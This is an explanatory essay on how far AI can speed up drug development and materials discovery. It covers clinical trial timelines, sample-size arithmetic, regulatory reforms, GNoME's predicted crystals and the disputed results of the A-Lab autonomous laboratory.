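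Whether AI caused the crowding is much less clear. The number of new targets that companies began testing each year fell from about 100 before the pandemic to 30 in 2024, while early and mid-stage venture investment tripled over a decade. Few AI-designed drugs were in trials for most of that time. L.E.K. Consulting suggests that investors had become warier of unproven biology, and Pearlman thinks crowding is as old as the modern drug industry. So Booth's claim about AI is a forecast, though a plausible one, because making a molecule cheaper doesn't make an untested target less risky.

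Demand for further designs also weakens when many programmes pursue the same target. Successful drugs against one target partly substitute for one another, so the hundredth programme adds less than the tenth, even if its molecule costs almost nothing to design.

Booth accepts that patients may still benefit. The best drug for a target is often not the first, and a crowded field gives more chances of finding it. Zasocitinib, for example, completely cleared the skin of more than twice as many patients as the rival TYK2 drug did. Booth worries instead about investors, whose average return falls when dozens of companies each pay for trials and only a few of the drugs sell well.

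### Whether AI can raise Phase II success

Optimists mostly accept that Phase II is the problem and expect AI to improve results there next. In the Boston Consulting Group's summary of its study, under the same title, Jayanth says AI could particularly improve Phase II and III, because many companies now use it to understand what drives a disease and to check targets. Phase I hardly tests the choice of target, so PitchBook's suggestion that better target selection may already explain some of the high success in that phase seems doubtful.

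Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners told Primack and Rychlewski that AI will "fundamentally disrupt the industry" once there is more data on cells and populations and, eventually, quantum computing. He also wants regulatory reform. Another investor, Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital, expects AI to help with statistics and regulatory paperwork but not with the hard and expensive work of enrolling patients at hundreds of sites.

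Shaywitz describes a more specific proposal from Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro. Koller thinks AI now designs excellent drug molecules, but often for the wrong biological targets, because biologists have measured so little of human disease. She wants to collect much more data on how human cells respond to disturbances, and to build models of particular diseases instead of one model of everything. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, the physician and cell biologist Anna Greka similarly argues for combining AI with biological experiments on a much larger scale. Both plans would raise the demand for physical tests, at least at first, because the models have to be trained on laboratory results.

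These hopes are reasonable because drugs whose targets have genetic support succeed more often, and this advantage seems to come from better evidence about disease, not from better molecules. If AI raised Phase II success from 36 to 50 per cent, companies would need to test 3.5 drugs in Phase II for each approval instead of 4.8. ProMarket argues that a company that reduced these failures even slightly would capture far more value than another maker of molecule-design software, but it considers whether AI can do this an open question.

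It will take a while to learn whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often than drugs have historically. Even if researchers knew the historical success rate exactly, they would need results from about 95 AI-designed drugs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 36 to 50 per cent. Haque and Sai-Palm found eight that had completed Phase II. If all 52 of the drugs between Phase I and Phase II also completed it, the total would be 60. Detecting a doubling of the success rate might take only about 14 drugs.

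## Why clinical trials take years, and what could shorten them

Evidence about AI-designed drugs builds up slowly because trials in people are slow. A drug's whole clinical programme took an average of 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), which uses IQVIA's data. If trials stay that slow, cheaper design will mostly mean more candidates competing for the same trial places. How much AI can help depends on which parts of the programme take up the ten years.

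### Where the time goes

The available timings come from different samples and years. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, an American research group, surveyed companies about opening sites, the hospitals and clinics that treat trial patients (CenterWatch, *Tufts CSDD*, 2018). It also timed 5,296 sites in 105 Phase II and III trials, according to Applied Clinical Trials. The figure below for gaps between trials is from IQVIA's *Global trends in R&D 2025* (2025). The closing time is from *Analysis of Paediatric Clinical Trial Characteristics and Activity Over 23 Years*, which covers one French research centre.

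| Part of the process | Measured time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and opening sites | 31.4 weeks | Administrative |
| Signing a contract with one site | 4.1 months at academic centres and hospitals, 1.1 at for-profit sites | Administrative |
| Recruiting patients | 16.3 months in 2025 | Supply of patients and sites |
| Treatment and follow-up | 16 weeks for psoriasis, three to five years for osteoporosis | Biological |
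| Last patient's last visit to formal closure | 9.6 months | Administrative |
| Gaps between one trial and the next | 17 months in total in 2024 | Administrative, including company decisions |
| FDA review | Usually 10 to 12 months | Administrative |

Some of these parts overlap, so they do not add up to the length of a programme. The closing time also includes waiting for other hospitals to finish the same trial.

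Approval to start is a small part of the delay. The FDA has 30 days to review a first human trial, but the French centre took an average of 6.3 months to get from ethics approval to starting a trial, and 4.3 more to include its first patient. Friends of Cancer Research's *Fast to Start, Slow to Scale* collected timings from eight drug companies for their pivotal cancer trials, the large ones meant to support a drug's approval, between 2020 and 2025. The first American site opened a median of 124 days after the company settled the trial's protocol, or detailed plan, compared with 308 days elsewhere. But opening three quarters of the planned American sites took another 309 days, compared with 34 to 126 in other regions. The companies blamed budget negotiations, repeated local reviews and overstretched sites, none of which a better molecule would change.

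Trials that are slow to open also tend to recruit poorly. *Evaluating the impact of delayed study startup on accrual in cancer studies* (Ratnayake, Do and colleagues, 2025) examined 315 completed studies at the University of Kansas Cancer Center. The 37 per cent that recruited at least 70 per cent of their target had taken a median of 140.5 working days to open, while the rest had taken 187. The delay may not have caused the shortfall, since a complicated trial can be both hard to approve and hard to fill. Long delays are not inevitable, since studies run by national research networks opened in a median of 89 working days, compared with 188 for industry studies.

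Recruitment is the hardest part to classify. Some of it is administrative, because a site must be open to recruit. The rest depends on how many people have the disease, meet the entry rules, live near a site and agree to take part. Average recruitment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, partly because cancer trials made up more of the total, although they recruited faster than before (IQVIA Institute, *Global R&D Trends 2026*, 2026).

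### How a stronger effect shrinks a trial

Patients vary in how they fare, whatever they take. The weaker a drug's effect is compared with that variation, the more people a trial needs to detect it. For a comparison of two averages, the standard formula is

n per group = 2(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. Setting z₁ to 1.96 means that a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to have an effect, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The formula then becomes 15.7 ÷ d², so doubling the effect cuts the number of patients by three quarters.

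The table applies this to a hypothetical trial that recruits 20 people a month. The trial takes seven months to open, a year to treat and follow the last patient, and four months to close and analyse the results.

| Effect (d) | Patients per group | Months to recruit both groups | Length of trial in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 39 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 17 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 6 | 29 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 2 | 25 |

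Raising the effect from 0.2 to 0.5 more than halves the length of the trial. Doubling it to 1.0 saves only about five more months, because little recruitment time is left to cut and the other 23 months don't change. Better drugs therefore shorten trials a lot at first but very little after that, unless administration and follow-up also become faster.

### Safety and slow outcomes

Many trials also have to be larger than this formula implies, because a developer must look for side effects as well as benefits. The United States, Europe and Japan agreed on a guideline for drugs that people take for more than six months to treat conditions that are not life-threatening. Under the American version, FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a developer should expect to give the drug to about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for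 a year. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* still lists the guideline as current.

Trials need many people partly for statistical reasons. If none of 100 people has a serious side effect in a year, the true rate is unlikely to be above 3 per cent. That upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people, so with no cases among 1,500 people it falls to 0.2 per cent. Even with 1,500 people, a side effect that affects one person in 1,000 has about a 22 per cent chance of not appearing at all.

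Under the guideline, a developer may need to test a drug on more people if animal studies or similar drugs suggest late side effects, or if the benefit is small. Fewer people may be enough if the disease is rare. The guideline does not cover drugs for life-threatening conditions, which is one reason cancer drugs can reach the market after smaller trials.

Zasocitinib shows how safety can affect the size of a trial. The pill cleared skin so much better than placebo that, by the equivalent formula for percentages, about a dozen people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Takeda enrolled 1,801 people in its two main trials, partly to compare the pill with an older drug. But even a perfect forecast of the skin results would not have revealed uncommon side effects.

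Trials also take longer when the outcome they measure is rare or slow to appear. Suppose that 1 per cent of untreated patients break a hip each year and a very good drug halves the rate. A three-year trial needs about 1,500 people per group to detect this, and a one-year trial needs about 4,700. A company can therefore save two years by recruiting about three times as many people, but only if it can find them and the drug works within the first year.

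### Amodei's forecast and Teslo's reply

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He meant AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including planning experiments for robots or people to carry out.

Amodei thinks more than half of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, about one a year, that are mostly new ways to measure or alter living things. The same few people often make them, and many could have been made much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. To Amodei, this suggests that a shortage of talent limits the rate of such discoveries, and that a large supply could raise it tenfold.

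He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because experiments are slow. Cells take days to grow, animal studies take months, and researchers have to repeat both since they cannot deduce every answer.

Amodei accepts that trials involve a lot of bureaucracy, but he blames much of their slowness on drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work" and so need huge studies. COVID-19 vaccines took nine months, and he thinks two months would have been possible. He thinks his forecast is compatible with trials taking about a year per drug, with many drugs in trials at once.

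In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Amodei that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei replied that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then assumed, for the sake of argument, that they would take a year.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the biologist Ruxandra Teslo attributes that figure to Amodei. He did not give it in the interview, but it matches his essay closely enough for her criticism to apply. Teslo co-founded a project that campaigns for trial reform, and she thinks a lack of intelligence is rarely the main obstacle to progress. She notes that London has a housing shortage even though architects have known how to build houses for centuries.

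Her main objection is that Amodei conflates a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even a drug that is certain to work needs trial sites, patients and time to take effect. She also doubts that AI can predict success with near certainty without many more small early trials, because developers train most of their models on data from cells and animals. The models would first need human data, which can arrive only as fast as people run trials.

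Osteoporosis is her best example. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like that after the menopause, and drugs that help these rats tend to help women. About 84 per cent of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, against 58 per cent across all diseases. Yet good prediction has not brought more candidates, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development. A Phase III trial must continue until enough participants have had fractures, which typically means following 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

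Trial costs may not be the whole explanation, though, since a new osteoporosis drug would also have to compete with cheap generics.

Amodei is right that better drugs have faster trials when the drugs are weak to begin with, as the sample-size formula shows, but Teslo is right that this gain runs out as drugs get stronger. The vaccines Amodei cites support her view more than his. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of cases, yet its main trial still enrolled more than 40,000 people. It finished quickly because infections were common, volunteers were plentiful, and governments and regulators had removed obstacles.

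Amodei and Teslo disagree less about policy. Amodei told Patel that AI would discover drugs so quickly that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up", and he wants lighter rules for drugs whose benefits are obvious. He also suggests in his essay that AI could eventually help redesign trials or make some unnecessary. Teslo expects little from AI here until governments change the rules.

Running many trials at once would also take many more volunteers. With the average trial sizes and success rates from Sertkaya and colleagues, and one trial per phase, each approved drug requires about 2,600 volunteers, including those in trials of drugs that fail. At that rate, 50 approvals a year require about 130,000 volunteers, and 500 would require 1.3 million. If every drug succeeded, that would fall to 460,000, which is still three and a half times as many as now. The world has enough people for that,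 but it may not have enough staffed sites or enough patients with each particular disease.

### AI for paperwork and recruitment

The clearest savings so far are in paperwork. After a trial, the company writes a long report of its statistics and side effects. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, a speaker from Anthropic said that this normally takes about nine weeks, but that its model Claude had drafted one for the drug company Novo Nordisk in five minutes, which a person then spent a few days checking. This is a vendor's account of its own product. If it is typical, and each of a drug's three phases ends about eight weeks sooner, the total saving is around half a year, or 5 per cent of a ten-year programme.

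Companies also use AI to find eligible patients and choose trial sites, but recruitment took longer on average in 2025 than in 2024. This suggests that any benefit is still too small to show up across the industry. The comparison is crude, though, because the mix of trials changed and few companies may have been using the tools seriously.

More ambitious uses would reduce the number of patients a trial needs. The company Unlearn.AI sells simulated control groups based on people in earlier trials. If regulators accepted a simulation in place of the whole placebo group, a trial with two equal groups could recruit half as many people. Mahajan's *AI After Drug Development* says the data for this is hard to get, because companies guard their old results and may have thrown away the tissue samples.

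Another use is choosing patients who are likely to respond. Artera AI used leftover samples from Phase III trials of prostate cancer treatments to build a model, which the FDA approved for predicting who will benefit from hormone-blocking therapy. Even Mahajan, whose employer Noetik makes similar models for cancer drugs, says of the whole approach that it is "not obviously true that any of it has borne fruit yet".

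### Surrogate endpoints

A trial can finish sooner if it measures something that changes early, such as tumour size or bone density, instead of waiting for deaths or fractures. Such a measure, called a surrogate endpoint, is useful only if it predicts the outcome patients care about, so its predictive validity matters, as it does for a computed score.

Surrogates seem to affect which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA accepted surrogates in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112 per cent more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 per cent. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, so surrogates may not explain the whole gap. But the study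 is some of the best evidence that faster tests increase demand for new drugs, and therefore for designs.

A bad surrogate can do great harm. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would prevent deaths. A large trial found in 1989 that two of the drugs increased deaths. Regulators therefore want strong evidence for a surrogate, and collecting it takes time. Teslo reports that the effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials lasted 12 years, mainly because companies held the data separately and none had much reason to pay for something its rivals could also use. AI could help analyse the pooled data, but somebody has to persuade the companies to share it.

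Some of the time saved by using a surrogate endpoint can be lost, because under the international safety guideline a drug that has shown its benefit only on a surrogate may need a larger safety study.

### Adaptive and platform trials

In an adaptive trial, researchers can make changes as results come in, according to rules they set beforehand. They might drop a dose that is not working or stop early when the answer is clear. A platform trial also keeps the same hospitals, protocol and control group running while drugs enter and leave. Testing four drugs in separate trials takes eight groups of patients, but on a platform with a shared control group it takes five.

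Britain's RECOVERY trial tested treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. Its organisers enrolled the first patient in March 2020, nine days after drafting the protocol. They minimised hospital staff's work by using a short online form at entry and another at the end, and they followed patients through national health records. The main outcome was whether a patient died within 28 days.

The trial showed in June 2020, less than 100 days after it began, that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saves lives. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* reports that 22.9 per cent of the 2,104 patients who received the drug died, compared with 25.7 per cent of the 4,321 who received usual care. Among patients on ventilators, it cut the death rate from 41.4 to 29.3 per cent. The trial soon also found that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not reduce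 deaths.

Dexamethasone had a modest overall effect, reducing deaths from 25.7 to 22.9 per cent. Detecting a difference that small normally takes about 3,700 people per group, the kind of large study that Amodei blames for slow trials. RECOVERY was still fast because nearly every hospital in the UK could take part with little paperwork. This supports Teslo's view that organisation can matter more than the size of a drug's effect.

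Few other trials could copy all of this. Hospitals were full of people with the same disease, the outcome took only four weeks to measure, and doctors had used dexamethasone for decades, so they knew its side effects and had it in stock. A new pill for a chronic disease would still need its year of safety data. But the short forms, the use of existing records and the shared control group could work for many common diseases.

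### Faster first trials in people

Reformers also want new drugs to reach their first human trial sooner. In Australia, an ethics committee at or near the hospital reviews most early trials, and the company only has to notify the national regulator, which can inspect or stop one. Trials in the United States need both an ethics review and the FDA's agreement. Teslo says Australian sites can start dosing people about twice as fast, but her figure comes from informal interviews with people in the industry, not from a measured comparison.

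China lets a trial start if its regulator has not objected within 60 working days. In 2025 it cut this limit to 30 working days for some innovative drugs, which is still longer than the FDA's 30 calendar days. If early trials are quicker in China, the reason is more likely to be large hospitals that recruit fast and can run small studies of their own.

The United States is now trying to catch up. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) sets out plans to clarify what the agency requires before a first trial. In September, the agency opened applications for a pilot of a faster process (FDA, 2026). Outside research institutions in this pilot will help companies write and review their trial plans, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*. The pilot is part of a wider effort called Operation Trialblazer, according to Wu's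 *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (2026).

The FDA projects that companies can save 6 to 12 months if they meet only the requirements that suit an early trial. Since the agency's review takes only 30 days, nearly all of that saving would have to come from less preparation, such as fewer animal studies and less manufacturing data. By November the acting commissioner was reporting strong interest in the pilot, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*, but that is not evidence that any drug reached patients sooner.

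As an experiment, the FDA is receiving results from two early trials as they come in, rather than after the company has collected and analysed them. This could shorten the gaps between phases, which add more than a year to an average programme.

Speeding up first trials would probably increase demand for designs more than a similar time saving in Phase III. First trials are small and fairly cheap, so a company could test several molecules in people and keep the best. These trials would also produce the human data that Teslo thinks AI models lack.

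### One pivotal trial and faster reviews

The FDA used to expect two pivotal trials before approving a drug. In February 2026, two senior officials at the agency announced that one would now normally be enough, along with other supporting evidence (Prasad and Makary, *One pivotal trial, the new default option for FDA approval*).

The change is smaller than it sounds, because 66 per cent of the new drugs approved in 2024 had already relied on a single trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. Most of those drugs were for cancer or rare diseases, so the new rule should matter most for common diseases, as the medical journal AJMC noted. It will also reduce the cost and number of patients needed more than the time, since companies often run their two trials at once. For a drug taken long-term, the remaining trial may have to be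 larger to supply enough safety data.

Requiring a second trial did help protect against approving useless drugs. At the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial and a one in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials. Supporting evidence from biology or related drugs can replace some of that protection, though it is less reliable than a second randomised trial. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA Will Now Default to One Clinical Trial for Drug Applications* expect the agency to keep asking for more evidence when a trial uses a short-term surrogate or nobody knows how the drug works.

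Reviews are getting faster for a few drugs. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for products it considers national priorities, with the goal of cutting their review time from the usual ten to twelve months to one or two. That could bring a successful drug to patients most of a year earlier, but the review comes after the trials have finished.

### Narrower treatments and the pool of patients

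AI may also make recruitment harder. Tomašev and colleagues warn that as AI gets better at matching treatments to particular kinds of patient, it could split the people available for trials into ever smaller groups. Developers also need enough volunteers from groups that trials have often left out, and some people in these groups distrust medical research or live far from a trial site.

The sample-size formula suggests that splitting patients into smaller groups can help trials as well as hurt them. Suppose a quarter of patients respond to a drug, with an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, and the rest do not respond. The average effect across all patients is 0.2, so a trial needs 784 people. If a test can pick out the responders, the trial needs only about 50. The pool of suitable patients is a quarter as large, but the trial needs only a sixteenth as many. Even if each quarter of the patients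 needed its own drug and trial, the four trials together would need about 200 people.

The number of people needed for safety data does not shrink in the same way. Four drugs for long-term use, at 1,500 people each, would need 6,000 in total, unless regulators accepted fewer for each drug because its market was small. Each drug would also need its own contracts, reviews and sites. If a narrower treatment is no more effective in the patients it suits, its trial needs as many people as before but must recruit them from a smaller group.

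## New materials, proteins and automated laboratories

New materials are easier to test than drugs in one respect, because a chemist can heat a few grams of powder without recruiting patients or waiting for a regulator. If automation can expand physical testing anywhere, it should be able to do so in materials laboratories. Public databases already hold millions of predicted crystals for these laboratories to test.

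### From a predicted crystal to a usable material

A crystal is a solid whose atoms sit in a repeating pattern. Before a predicted crystal can go into a battery or a solar panel, researchers have to:

1. calculate whether it is stable
2. find a recipe that produces it
3. check that the product really is the predicted crystal
4. measure whether it has useful properties
5. make it reliably and cheaply in bulk.

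The stability calculation compares the crystal's energy with that of the compounds it could break down into. If its energy is, for example, 30 milli-electronvolts (meV) per atom lower than that of the lowest-energy mixture of known compounds with the same overall composition, the crystal is stable against breaking down into them. Chemists say it lies on the convex hull, the set of lowest-energy compounds. They usually calculate the energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. A DFT calculation takes hours, but an attempt to make the crystal can take months, according to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

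A stable crystal still needs a recipe, meaning a set of starting powders and a way of heating them. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, call synthesis the main bottleneck in finding new materials. They rate recipes with a score in which lower is better:

recipe score = w₀ × ΔG + w₁ × C₁ + w₂ × C₂

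ΔG is the energy change when the ingredients form the target. C₁ measures how strongly the ingredients tend to form other compounds instead, C₂ measures how readily the target reacts with leftover ingredients, and the w's are weights. Two lanthanum oxides show why the recipe matters. Both are about 30 meV per atom above the hull, but the published recipe for one scores 40 and the recipe for the other scores 102, because the second recipe's ingredients have a much stronger tendency to form a different compound.

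Schlesinger and colleagues applied both measures to 2,673 oxides that a generative AI model had proposed. About 60 per cent were more than 100 meV per atom above the hull, which makes them unlikely to form. Of the other 1,057, about 60 per cent had no recipe scoring below 100, a limit that 92 per cent of successful published recipes meet. About one proposal in six passed both checks. Four AI models built to predict whether a crystal can be made generally overestimated the chances of making these oxides.

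To check the product, chemists shine X-rays through the powder and compare the resulting pattern with the one the predicted crystal should produce. They then test whether the material is useful. A solid battery electrolyte, for example, has to conduct ions well, remain stable where it touches the electrodes, and suit high-volume manufacturing. Bisht and colleagues note that no single easily computed number covers all of these requirements.

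### GNoME's 380,000 crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind greatly increased the supply of crystal designs with GNoME, an AI system that predicts which crystals are likely to be stable. GNoME generated candidates by altering known crystals or trying chemical formulas, and a neural network picked the ones most likely to be stable. Its picks were then checked with density functional theory (DFT) calculations, and the results became training data for the next round.

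Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, reported 2.2 million new crystals that were stable relative to previously known materials. About 380,000 remained stable when also compared with one another. The share of the neural network's picks that passed a check using density functional theory (DFT) rose from under 10 per cent to more than 80 per cent, but DFT is itself a calculation, so this shows only that the network could predict the result of another calculation.

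Merchant and Cubuk also found that outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the new crystals. These matches support GNoME's predictions but don't show that anyone had used them. The 736 are 0.2 per cent of the 380,000 crystals, but that figure is not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

There seems to be no reliable newer count. Slides by Google DeepMind's Aykol (2024) still gave 736, but also described new chlorides that chemists had made with the help of GNoME's stability predictions. A later review, *From prediction to realization*, reports that laboratories had made several hundred of the millions of crystals predicted by AI. Nobody seems to have announced a commercial product made from a GNoME crystal.

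In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) doubted that most of the entries in the database were worth making. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. More than 41,000 of the 384,870 entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which is so rare that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram. They also picked ten entries at random and found that each was closely related to a known crystal.

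Their most important objection concerns disorder. GNoME assigns every element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in a real crystal, similar elements often swap places at random. A prediction can therefore look like a new compound when it is only a tidier version of an old one. DFT misses this because researchers usually run it for a temperature of absolute zero, where random mixing has no advantage. Chemists make most crystals in a furnace. When two elements share positions equally, mixing lowers the free energy by up to

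kT × ln 2

for each atom involved, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C that comes to 76 meV, or 38 meV per atom if half of the atoms take part. Many predicted crystals are stable by a smaller margin than that.

Cheetham and Seshadri checked only small samples, and ten matches out of ten could occur even if the true share were as low as about 70 per cent. A close relative of a known crystal can also be valuable, since a small substitution sometimes changes a material's properties greatly. Cheetham and Seshadri welcomed a larger stock of compounds in principle, because most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring compounds that chemists already had.

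Still, a laboratory can already download for free hundreds of thousands of crystal structures that appear stable, so it needs a better way to choose among them more than it needs another million.

### When chemists try the predictions

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 predicted three-element compounds, all listed in public databases as stable or nearly stable. They used arc melting, a quick and cheap method that fuses the ingredients with an electric arc.

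| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted crystal | 6 |
| The right composition in a different ordered structure | 2 |
| A crystal with some elements mixed at random | 11 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Something unclear, but not the predicted crystal | 4 |

Only three of the six successes were entirely new compounds, so the hit rate for new compounds was 9 per cent. Chemists had already reported two of the others, and the sixth had a structure already known for the same three elements in different proportions. A compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium shows the effect of disorder. One database listed it as stable by 12 meV per atom, but after a week at 1,000 °C its molybdenum and iridium atoms were still not in the predicted positions.

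An existing model that estimates the chance of disorder from the chemical formula alone could have predicted some of these failures. Dropping every target it rated more likely than not to be disordered would have avoided at least 14 of the 34 tests and kept all three new compounds, raising the hit rate to about 15 per cent. That rate is a rough estimate because it rests on only three successes.

Hit rates vary widely between groups of materials. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one earlier team that made 15 of its 16 predicted compounds, all from one well-understood chemical family. Another team tried 15 sulphides and selenides and made none. A failure can also reflect the method, since a compound that arc melting does not produce might form under slower heating.

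### A-Lab and its 17 days

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces self-driving laboratories to Eve, a robot that his group built for early drug discovery. The best-known example in materials is A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. According to Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, it works like this:

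1. Researchers give it a target crystal that should be stable and should survive in air.
2. One AI model suggests up to five recipes, based on published recipes for similar compounds, and another chooses the temperature.
3. Robots weigh and mix the powders and put them into small crucibles.
4. A robotic arm loads the crucibles into one of four furnaces.
5. After the samples cool, another arm takes them to be ground up and measured with X-rays.
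6. AI models estimate which compounds the powder contains and how much of each.
7. If the target makes up no more than half of the product, the software uses the results to propose a new recipe, and the cycle repeats until it succeeds or runs out of recipes.

In its 2023 campaign, A-Lab ran for 17 days and tried about 21 recipes a day. Its creators reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets.

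Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon questioned the results and worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton to analyse them. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covered the 41 compounds and two more that A-Lab's team had made with some human help. They concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered compounds that A-Lab had mistaken for new ordered ones. Its software had also fitted many of the X-ray patterns badly, and Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the fitting was at a "completely novice human level".

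X-ray patterns are easy to misread because X-rays scatter off electrons, so elements with similar numbers of electrons look nearly alike. A pattern that fits the predicted crystal may fit a known one just as well. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must first rule out known materials.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the samples better. In the later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that by "novel" they had meant new to A-Lab's software, not necessarily to science. They removed one target the software had seen in training, re-examined the other 40 reported successes by hand and confirmed 36. The X-ray data were inconclusive for the remaining four.

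A-Lab's official result is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63 per cent, counting partly disordered versions of a target as successes. Di Gianluca and colleagues use a stricter standard that counts only new compounds with the predicted order, and by that standard the number could be zero. Critics and creators agree that the robots mixed, heated and measured hundreds of samples with little help. People took much longer to identify the samples.

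### Throughput, cost and breakdowns

More recent projects have automated other kinds of test.

| Project | Physical tests | Time | Tests per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, 2023 | 353 recipes | 17 days | 21 | 36 of 57 targets made |
| Altrove, 2025 | 24 samples | 3 days | 8 | 7 targets made |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026 | 36,000 reactions | 6 months | about 200 | Cost of making a protein cut by 40% |

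*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) describes how Altrove, a materials company in Paris, started with 4.4 million predicted crystals, including GNoME's. An AI score for how easy each would be to make, followed by filters for cost, toxicity and type of compound, cut the list to about 500. The team tried to make 24 of these, heating the samples in two batches of 12. Eight samples stuck so firmly to their crucibles that they couldn't be analysed, and seven of the other 16 matched the intended crystal. Most of the seven were not new, including the one from GNoME, which another group had already reported making.

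In the largest project, OpenAI's GPT-5 model designed experiments to improve cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of cells rather than living cells. Robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran the experiments, and GPT-5 analysed the results. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that protein cost 40 per cent less per gram than with the previous best method, and that each litre yielded 27 per cent more. The final cost was $422 per gram for a standard test protein, according to R&D World. OpenAI argued in its announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), that much of life science is limited by how quickly researchers can repeat experiments.

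These daily rates do not show which laboratory is most efficient, because mixing liquids in tiny wells is much quicker than baking a powder. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) says a fair figure should also come with the time each batch takes, the number of machines running in parallel, and the cost of failed attempts and repeats.

The $422 is the cost of the protein, not of an experiment. To illustrate the cost per experiment, suppose a laboratory like A-Lab costs $2 million a year to own and run (an invented figure). At 21 recipes a day for 300 days a year, each recipe would cost about $320. A-Lab needed about ten recipes for each compound it made, so a success would cost roughly $3,100. If the robots stood idle half the time, that cost would double. Automated laboratories therefore need a steady supply of worthwhile candidates, which is one way more testing capacity can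 raise demand for designs.

Breakdowns also add to the cost. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), a review of laboratories that work with materials such as gels, describes physical problems as more common than poor choices by the software. Dispensers clog, chemicals age, instruments drift, and the software proposes mixtures that separate or set too early.

The software also has to distinguish between kinds of failure. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) separates recipes that do not work from bad measurements and from dropped or blocked samples. If the software records a stuck crucible as a failed recipe, its data on the chemistry will be wrong, and it may avoid good candidates later.

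A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets, mostly for chemical reasons. Eleven involved reactions that were too slow. One failed because an ingredient evaporated, and another because the mixture melted into a glass. Three probably failed because the stability calculations were wrong, and the last was never expected to be stable. Researchers later made two of the 17 by regrinding the powders by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, which A-Lab's software had no option for.

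### Why proteins are quicker to test

Every new crystal needs its own recipe, but laboratories can make most small proteins with the same procedure. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order can be encoded in DNA. The laboratory buys the DNA for each design, and cells or cell extracts use it to make the protein. The laboratory can then test many designs side by side.

*Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) cites a project that measured how stably proteins fold. The researchers attached each protein to a piece of DNA that identified it, added enzymes that cut up unfolded proteins, and read the DNA attached to the proteins that survived. They obtained about 776,000 good measurements, more than 2,000 times as many results as A-Lab's whole campaign produced.

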